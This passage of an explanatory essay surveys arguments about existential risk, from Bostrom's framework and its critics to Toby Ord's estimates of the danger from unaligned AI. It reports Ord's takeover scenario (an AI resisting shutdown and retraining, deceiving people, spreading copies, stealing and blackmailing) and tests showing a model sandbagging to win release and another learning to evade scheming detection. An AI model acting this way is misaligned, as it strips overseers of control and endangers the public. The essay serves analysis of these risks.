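| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them | Hostile extraterrestrials destroy a flourishing civilization |

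Extinction in the very distant future does not necessarily belong in the table. If humanity achieves a reasonably large part of its potential and then dies with the universe, Bostrom calls that an existential success.

The scheme leads Bostrom to an unusual view of sustainability, that humanity should look for a safe path to maturity instead of trying to stay as it is. He compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air. A rocket is stable on the launch pad and in space, but not in between. If it burns just enough fuel to hover, it stays up a little longer and then crashes. It does better to burn fuel faster and escape the Earth's gravity.

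Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a weapon that almost anyone can make and nobody can defend against, so he does not argue for developing everything as fast as possible. Nuclear weapons might have been a black ball if they had not required rare and expensive material. He concedes that nobody has worked out the right course for humanity the way engineers have worked out how much fuel a rocket needs.

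### Where AI enters

Bostrom lists machine intelligence, biotechnology and nanotechnology among the future technologies that probably account for most of the risk, but he assigns AI no probability and gives it no section of its own. He also fears that new research money would go to minor risks that established disciplines can study easily, rather than to superintelligence, totalitarianism and other subjects that fit no familiar method.

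AI's role is most distinctive in the class of existential risk that Bostrom calls flawed realization. By "humanity" he means intelligent life that originated on Earth, of any species, so a machine civilization that replaced human beings would not automatically count as extinction. He describes a rich and technologically advanced future in which nobody enjoys the wealth, because the machines have no experiences. If the machines had good experiences, his definition would leave open whether a catastrophe had occurred.

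### Thorstad's objection

Bostrom's calculation treats averting a catastrophe as securing the whole future, but a civilization that survives this century could still perish in the next. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad uses a simple model from Ord to show how much this later risk matters.

Suppose that every century of human existence has the same value *v* and carries the same risk *r* of extinction. Humanity survives the first century with probability 1 − *r*, the first two with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is:

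*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

If *r* is 20%, the entire future is worth 4*v*, or four centuries.

Suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. Surviving is worth *v* for this century plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for all later ones, a total of *v*/*r*, so the gain is *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*. Even removing all of this century's risk adds only *v*, which raises the value of the future from 4*v* to 5*v*.

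The answer does not depend on the level of risk, because a higher risk means more danger to remove but a shorter future to save, and the two effects cancel. This is awkward for anyone who believes, as Bostrom and Ord do, both that the risk is high and that reducing it has astronomical value. More generous assumptions help less than one might expect. If the value of each century grows with the square of the time elapsed, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth this century is worth 4.5*v*. If the value per century is constant, cutting the risk by a tenth in every century forever is worth five-ninths of *v*.

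Thorstad still sees value in the work. If a century contains 10 billion lives, cutting its risk by a tenth is worth a billion of them, though this is far below Bostrom's numbers. Bostrom's low estimate of 10¹⁶ lives assumes that humanity lasts 10 million centuries. At a constant risk, humanity would last that long on average only if the risk were about one in 10 million per century.

### The reply that risk will fall

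The obvious answer is that the risk will not stay constant. Bostrom had already given reasons to think a civilization would be much safer after technological maturity. It would have colonies that no disaster on a single planet could destroy, few dangerous technologies left to discover, and superintelligent advice. Thorstad calls the general idea the time of perils, after the astronomer Carl Sagan's phrase, and agrees that it could restore the astronomical value if two conditions hold.

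The dangerous period must be short, and the risk afterwards must be very low. Suppose that the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.1% a century from then on. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth saves humanity with probability 0.02. Humanity then has a 0.8 chance of surviving the second century, after which it can expect about 1,000 more centuries. The cut is therefore worth 16*v*, or 160*v* if the later risk is 0.01%. But if the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the same cut is worth only 0.1*v* at either later risk, because humanity would almost certainly die out before reaching safety.

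Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting such a fall in risk inconclusive. Closer unity between nations would give governments more reason to protect everyone, but he puts the improvement for the largest countries at no more than twentyfold. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, richer societies spend enough on safety to drive risk towards zero, but the danger comes from consumption, whereas most people who worry about extinction blame technology. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids, but Thorstad doubts that a few Martian colonists could hold off a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth.

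In a footnote, he sets aside the possibility that AI will end the dangerous period, perhaps by putting civilization under the control of a single system able to manage the other risks. This is a large omission because few other proposals would make risk fall both soon and by a large amount.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, an online reply to Thorstad, takes up this point. Nuclear war can happen in any year that the weapons exist, but the arrival of superintelligence may be a danger that humanity faces only once. If people survive it, a friendly superintelligence might remove the other risks. The reply estimates a 5–10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. Even a 5% chance of 10 million centuries is worth 500,000 centuries, so removing a 20% risk of extinction now would be worth about 100,000*v* instead of *v*.

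The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, whom Thorstad quotes in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, argues that a 1% chance of such a future would be enough. The arithmetic is correct, so doubts about the time of perils defeat Bostrom's argument only if they are very strong. But the 1% still needs to be justified, because the hypothesis is that a risk now thought to be high will soon drop to almost nothing and stay there for millions of years. *Extinction risk and longtermism* puts the figure at 5%, but when a reader asked why it should not be 0.5% or 50%, the only justification given was a subjective judgment.

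### Very small chances of very large gains

In a note, Bostrom concedes that theories which add up value have unresolved problems with infinite values and extremely small chances. His own example raises the second problem, since it depends on a probability of 10⁻²² once his 1% credence in the larger estimate is included. By the same reasoning, a person should let a billion people die for a tiny chance of creating a sufficiently enormous future, and anyone could win the argument by proposing an even larger one. Philosophers call this fanaticism. Some of Bostrom's defenders accept calculations of this kind. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives the 10⁵² figure a 0.01% chance of being right and calculates that cutting the risk by one part in 10²⁰ would create 10²⁸ extra lives.

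The case for reducing existential risk does not depend on such sums. If the risk is really 10–20%, an existential catastrophe is not improbable, and a large international effort might lower the risk by a whole percentage point. On the Earth-only estimate, that reduction would be worth 10¹⁴ lives if survival secured the future. The difficulty is more serious for an individual donor or researcher, whose chance of making the difference is tiny, and for the claim that even the smallest reduction is worth more than saving a billion people.

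One way to avoid fanaticism is to put an upper limit on how good the world can be. But then the value of helping people today depends on how much good already exists elsewhere, including in ancient societies and alien civilizations, which seems absurd.

### Whose idea of potential?

Carla Zoe Cremer, then at FHI, and Luke Kemp, then at a similar centre in Cambridge, published a first version of *Democratising Risk* in 2021. In the 2024 version, they object that Bostrom's definition assumes a particular view of the good, because his four classes of existential risk treat technological maturity as the goal of history. If people lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technical progress, he would classify the result as permanent stagnation, and therefore as an existential catastrophe, just as he would a nuclear war that killed everyone.

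Cremer and Kemp trace this to three beliefs that few people share: that humans should become something more than human, that morality requires the greatest total well-being, and that the far future should dominate present decisions. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes the second belief. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular view may be correct, but they object to a small and influential group using it to decide which risks the rest of humanity takes. They want researchers to study the causes of extinction separately from the question of which futures are best.

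The charge about stagnation is largely fair. Bostrom says that a catastrophe need not be bad all things considered to meet his definition, but he also calls stagnation comparable in seriousness to extinction. His better defence is that he is concerned with lost opportunities. A society that chose a simple life and could change its mind would keep its potential even if it never used it. Such a society might therefore not count as an existential catastrophe under his general definition, although it would under his table of classes.

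Bostrom also argues that people can reject his simplified moral theory and still want to prevent existential catastrophe. The philosopher Robert Adams, for example, thinks people owe some loyalty to the human future as a shared project, which includes the search for knowledge, the arts and the hope for a more just society. Others may feel a duty to pass on what their ancestors left them, or believe that God would object to the destruction of creation. Cremer and Kemp reply that such views give reasons to prevent extinction without showing that the far future outweighs everything else. They are right, so these views support a much weaker conclusion than Bostrom's arithmetic does.

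Bostrom's appeal to uncertainty is more persuasive. People may be badly mistaken about what is valuable, so they have reason to preserve the ability to find out and change course. He imagines a reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wants. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, they might choose a future that looked ideal but was terrible. People can keep options open without knowing what humanity's potential is, but they still have to judge which options are worth keeping, and Cremer and Kemp want that judgment to come from public deliberation.

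### Whether survival is enough

A more recent criticism comes from people who share Bostrom's concern for the far future. In *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) distinguishes surviving, meaning avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, from flourishing, meaning how good the future is if humanity survives. If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving but would then achieve only 10% of the value of the best feasible future, eliminating the remaining risk would add 20% × 10%, or 2% of that value. Making the futures in which humanity survives as good as possible would add 80% × 90%, or 72%, 36 times as much.

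These figures are illustrative, although MacAskill says they are close to his own views. They compare the sizes of two problems, not what anyone can do about them. He thinks the strongest objection to his position is that people may not be able to improve the far future in this way, and he claims only that the two kinds of work are of similar priority.

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue against maxipok with a hypothetical case. They imagine that terrorists will soon be able to kill everyone with biological weapons, and that a strong world government would reduce the chance of extinction this century from 1% to zero. But the government would be somewhat authoritarian and would make the future 5% less valuable forever. Maxipok favours creating it, even though this would lower the expected value of the future from 0.99 to 0.95, where 1 is the value of a future without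 extinction or the government. If the terrorists had a 10% chance of success, the expected value would be 0.90 without the government and 0.95 with it, and maxipok would give the right answer.

The rule would be safe if nearly all futures were either close to worthless or close to the best possible. MacAskill and Assadi quote Bostrom's earlier suggestion that many good civilizations would approach the best track over time. They doubt this because a permanent dictator might know what was good and not care, or groups with different values might divide up space, with some using their shares well and others badly. AI could make such arrangements last because a system assigned to enforce a constitution could copy itself exactly, keep backups in many places and check that its goals had not changed.

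A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, the authors' summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, replied that most lasting arrangements of this kind would leave the future less than 10% as good as it could have been, and so would count as existential catastrophes. Bostrom's class of flawed realization includes futures that achieve only a small part of their potential, so MacAskill's typical surviving future may already be a catastrophe. Maxipok would then recommend much of the work that MacAskill wants. It would still leave out a permanent loss of 5%, which is too small to call drastic but amounts to 500 trillion lives on Bostrom's low estimate.

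## The Precipice and its one-in-ten estimate for unaligned AI, 2020–2026

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance that unaligned AI will cause an existential catastrophe within a century at one in ten. Unaligned AI is, roughly, a highly capable system whose goals differ from what people want. Bostrom's 2013 paper gave no separate probability for AI.

The title is Ord's name for the present era, in which humanity's power has grown much faster than its wisdom. He puts the total existential risk over the next hundred years at one in six, and argues that a risk this high cannot last, because people will either reduce it or be destroyed by it. At one in six per century, humanity would have a 48% chance of surviving four centuries ((5/6)⁴ ≈ 0.48). The argument depends on a high starting figure, as Ord acknowledged in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler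 and Harris, 2020), an interview for the careers charity 80,000 Hours. At 1% per century, humanity would have even odds of lasting 69 centuries, so the present would not be a brief crisis.

Ord wants humanity to reach existential security, a lasting state of low existential risk. That means dealing with the immediate dangers and building norms, treaties and institutions to limit new ones. At a seminar described by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, he suggested starting by spending 1% of global GDP.

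Ord gives humanity a 50% chance of avoiding every existential catastrophe and achieving something close to its best future, according to a database of risk estimates compiled by Michael Aird (Aird 2020). Combined with his five-in-six chance that humanity survives this century, that implies a 60% chance of success if it does. Ord therefore assumes the steep fall in risk that Thorstad says is necessary for survival to have astronomical value.

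### The table of estimates

Ord's best guesses for the next hundred years are as follows.

| Source of existential catastrophe | Chance |
|---|---|
| All natural risks (asteroids, supervolcanoes, exploding stars) | 1 in 10,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
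| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks, such as nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Total | 1 in 6 |

He offers these as orders of magnitude and says each could easily be three times too high or too low, so his figure for AI could be anywhere from about 3% to 30%. The rows add up to 19%, slightly more than his overall estimate of one in six, partly because he rounded them and partly because humanity can lose its future only once.

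The figure for natural risks has the best evidence. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If the natural risk were 1% a century, the chance of surviving that long would be 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about two in a billion. Ord concludes that the natural risk must be below about one in 2,000 a century, including dangers that nobody has discovered yet. The problem Tegmark and Bostrom raised about colliders also applies here, since only survivors can look back on the record.

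There is no such record for AI. When Ord's interviewers asked whether the least precedented dangers ranked highest in his table, he agreed that the two were strongly connected, because a long record is the evidence that a risk is low. He added that new evidence could change the large, uncertain figures most.

### The argument about AI

Ord makes his case about AI in 13 pages, which one reader posted online in full and called "the best way so far to explain AI risk." Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter relied on a machine that rapidly redesigns itself, which Ord treats as only one possibility.

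Ord begins with the prospect of machines that outperform people at almost everything. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero went from novice to grandmaster at chess in four hours by playing against itself, and the same algorithm mastered Go. In a 2016 survey, more than 300 leading machine learning researchers gave, on average, a 50% chance that by 2061 AI would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Ord thinks intelligence is why humans control their own future and chimpanzees do not. He argues that if humans build something more intelligent, they should expect to lose that control unless they have a very good plan for keeping it.

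One plan is to give the machine human values. Ord considers systems trained by reinforcement learning to earn as much reward as possible. Designers can write the reward rule themselves or let the system infer it from watching people, as when a program learns to fly a drone by observing an expert. Neither method is close to working for human values as a whole, because those values are too subtle to write down, and people disagree about them and change their minds. Any near-term attempt would leave out something important, and the more power the system had to change the world, the more the omission would matter.

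Switching the machine off may not work either. A system collects less reward when it is off, so a sufficiently intelligent one has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if it does not fear death. For the same reason, it would resist changes to its reward rule, acquire money and computers, and hide its actions until people could no longer stop it. Sceptics joke that a machine clever enough to take over the world would somehow fail to notice that nobody wanted it to. Ord replies that it would notice, and that this is why it would deceive people. Researchers do not know how to build a system that would instead change its own goals when it noticed that they conflicted with what people wanted.

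The AI would not need robots either. Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan gained power by persuading other people to fight for them. Ord imagines an AI that hides thousands of copies of itself on the internet, takes over millions of poorly protected computers, steals money through them, and then pays or blackmails people to do its physical work. Human criminals have already done each of these things. The last step from something like a criminal empire to control of the world is more speculative. He suggests the AI might manipulate national leaders, develop new weapons or make itself more intelligent.

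Unaligned AI might not cause extinction. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that an AI might keep humans alive as the most interesting thing within its reach. He would still count this as an existential catastrophe, because people would have permanently lost control of their future.

The argument is strongest for a machine that pursues a fixed goal as far as it can. Ord said he would be much less worried about a very intelligent system that only answered questions, if nobody could or would turn it into an agent, meaning a system that acts in the world to achieve goals. In The Precipice, he says the case for AI risk is the most speculative for any of the major risks.

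### Where one in ten comes from

In the interview, Ord broke his estimate into two parts. He sees about a 50% chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity this century and, if they do, a 20% chance that they will lose control of the future as a result. Multiplying the two gives 10%.

Ord bases the 50% on his knowledge of the field and on surveys of experts and the public. The figure is less solid than it looks, because the survey answers varied with the wording of the question. Ord reports in a footnote that some researchers in the 2016 survey were asked about automating all occupations instead of all tasks, and their date for a 50% chance was 2138, beyond the century his estimate covers. A repeat of the survey in 2023, with 2,778 researchers, showed a similar gap, with 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

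Ord's 20% is a judgment based mainly on the views of people trying to align AI with human values, who find the task extremely difficult and are not very hopeful. He rejects the view that the risk should be treated as tiny until proven otherwise, and thinks a reasonable person might start anywhere between 5% and 95%. This argument is a good answer to anyone who assumes the risk is zero, but its range allows a total risk of anywhere from 2.5% to 47.5%.

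The researchers in the 2016 survey were also less worried than Ord. Their median estimate was a 5% chance that the long-term effect of such AI would be extremely bad, for example human extinction. If Ord had used the survey's median for this part of his estimate too, his total would have been 2.5%. In the interview he said that 2% was not very different from his own figure, that modest evidence could move someone from one to the other, and that both called for much the same action.

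Ord's total of one in six already allows for people responding to the danger. If humanity mostly ignored these risks, he would put the total at about one in three. He expects near misses with AI and engineered pandemics to alarm people into action. His one in ten for AI is part of the one-in-six total, so it presumably allows for a response too, but he gives no separate figure for AI without a response. He does not expect the danger alone to stop AI development, because estimates of the risk will differ and the people who go ahead will tend to be those who think it is small.

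It is also unclear what Ord's one in ten covers, a problem that Aird warns is common with such estimates. The Precipice mentions two other dangers, a gradual transfer of power to AI systems and the deliberate misuse of powerful AI, but its table of risk estimates has no row for either. Ord describes the 10% as the chance of losing control of the future, which seems to include the gradual transfer. If the figure leaves out misuse, his estimate for AI as a whole should be higher.

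### Lower estimates

James Fodor, who reviewed the book in 2020, estimated the risk at 0.05%, one two-hundredth of Ord's figure. He agreed that there was about an even chance of AI able to outperform people this century. He then gave a 10% chance to each of three further steps: that the AI could seize power, that it would have a reason to, and that it would kill everyone or keep control permanently. His estimate is the product of these four probabilities, 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1.

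Fodor said nobody should take his numbers very seriously, and his reasons are more useful. He argues that power depends on cooperation and loyalty as well as intelligence. Hitler and Stalin were not the greatest minds of their time, and they took over governments that already existed. He also argues that people often settle for what is good enough rather than maximizing, and that an AI might do the same. Even an AI that took over might later change its values, so its rule would not necessarily ruin the future forever.

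These are real gaps in Ord's argument, but they do not justify 10% for each step. Fodor would get Ord's 20% if he gave each of the three steps a chance of about 58%. A person could accept all of Fodor's objections and still choose a number well above 10%, especially for the last step, because an AI strong enough to defeat every government would be hard to remove.

Fodor puts the risk from engineered pandemics at two in a million. If he is right about that and about AI, the rest of Ord's table still adds up to about one in 18 a century. Most of that comes from the rows for unforeseen and other risks, which have the least argument to support them.

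Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at FHI, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next century at 0.1–1%. He said AI was the only entry in Ord's table he meaningfully disagreed with. In 80,000 Hours' *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, he said he wanted "the arguments to be much more sussed out" before he would urge people to leave other good work for AI. He still thought a risk as large as his estimate justified a great deal of concern.

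Aird's database includes much higher estimates from others in the field, such as 50% from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, thought that failure to align AI reduced the expected value of the future by about 10%, but called the number "kind of random". Aird cautions that many of these people had seen one another's estimates, so agreement among them is weak evidence.

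The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 89 superforecasters, who had done unusually well on earlier, mostly short-term questions, and 80 experts on AI and other risks. Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and tried to persuade one another. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap between the two groups' forecasts.

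Both figures are well below Ord's, though they cover only extinction, not a world in which people survive under an AI's control. The superforecasters underestimated the pace of AI progress. Their median date for AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. AI systems did so in 2025. This is a reason to give the superforecasters' low figure less weight, although forecasters who misjudge how fast AI will improve may still be right about how dangerous it will be.

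### Ord's reassessment

Ord returned to his estimates in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk he gave in February 2024. When he wrote the book, the leading systems were game-playing agents that learned to win against any opposition. By 2024 they were language models, which learn by predicting the next word in a vast amount of human writing. Ord argued that these systems are not inherently agents, so the scenario in his book did not directly apply to them. Their training data also included a great deal about human values, which shifted the problem from giving a machine enough information about ethics to making it care. He thought language models might level off near human ability because they were learning to imitate human writing.

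Ord was more worried about competition. Microsoft and Google were now racing each other, and Microsoft had released a chatbot that threatened some of its users. But governments had begun to pay attention. In 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety at a summit in Britain. Ord judged the overall picture for AI mixed and gave no new number, because none of his estimates had moved enough to change his heavily rounded figures.

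The more reassuring half of this account did not last. In the podcast episode *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (November 2025), Ord said that language models had become more like agents again, which he found sad. Developers were adding reinforcement learning to models already trained on human text, and this was pushing the models past human level in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) uses the programmer Andrej Karpathy as an example of how quickly opinion changed. He dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October 2025 and two months later said they were transforming his profession. By July 2026 AI had disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, so human writing had not limited what these systems could do.

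Ord's distinction between knowing human values and caring about them has held up better. He described tests in which OpenAI's o3 model deliberately performed badly after being told that it would not be released if it did too well. In another experiment, researchers trained a model to stop scheming, and it learned to avoid detection instead. These test results support the book's claim that a system may understand what people want and work around it, but they do not show that a model could take over anything. Ord also saw it as a large and unexpected advantage that the models reason in plain English, because researchers can often read what they are planning.

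Ord now considers the case for AI risk less speculative than it was in 2020, and he sees AI as the greatest risk of this decade. But he still thinks progress could stall or alignment could prove easier than people fear.

In July 2026 Ord told Wiblin (2026) that his median date for transformative AI was 2038. By this he meant systems that are capable of taking over the world and have at least doubled the speed of scientific progress. He could not rule out their arrival within nine months. He thought AI improving itself would probably not set off an intelligence explosion. He called for a moratorium on superintelligence and argued that the United States and China could find ways to verify one.

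This date is hard to reconcile with the old estimate. In 2020 Ord gave a 50% chance that AI more intelligent than humanity would be developed within a century, and he now gives about the same chance to something at least as powerful within 12 years. If he still thought that people had a 20% chance of losing control of it, the risk from systems built by 2038 alone would reach 10%, with most of the century still to come. He may have become more optimistic about keeping control, but he has not published a new figure for it.

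### Influence on governments and the end of the institute

In September 2021 the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, drew on *The Precipice* in a speech on climate change to the UN General Assembly, quoting Ord's comparison of humanity to a teenager just old enough to get into serious trouble. Ord also points to Britain's 2023 AI summit as a sign that governments have begun to take existential risk seriously. The book may have contributed to the summit, but the release of ChatGPT and public warnings from leading AI scientists are more obvious causes.

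Oxford closed FHI on 16 April 2024, two months after Ord's talk. According to the institute, it had faced growing administrative obstacles within the Faculty of Philosophy, which froze its fundraising and hiring in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew its remaining staff's contracts. Ord now works at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative.
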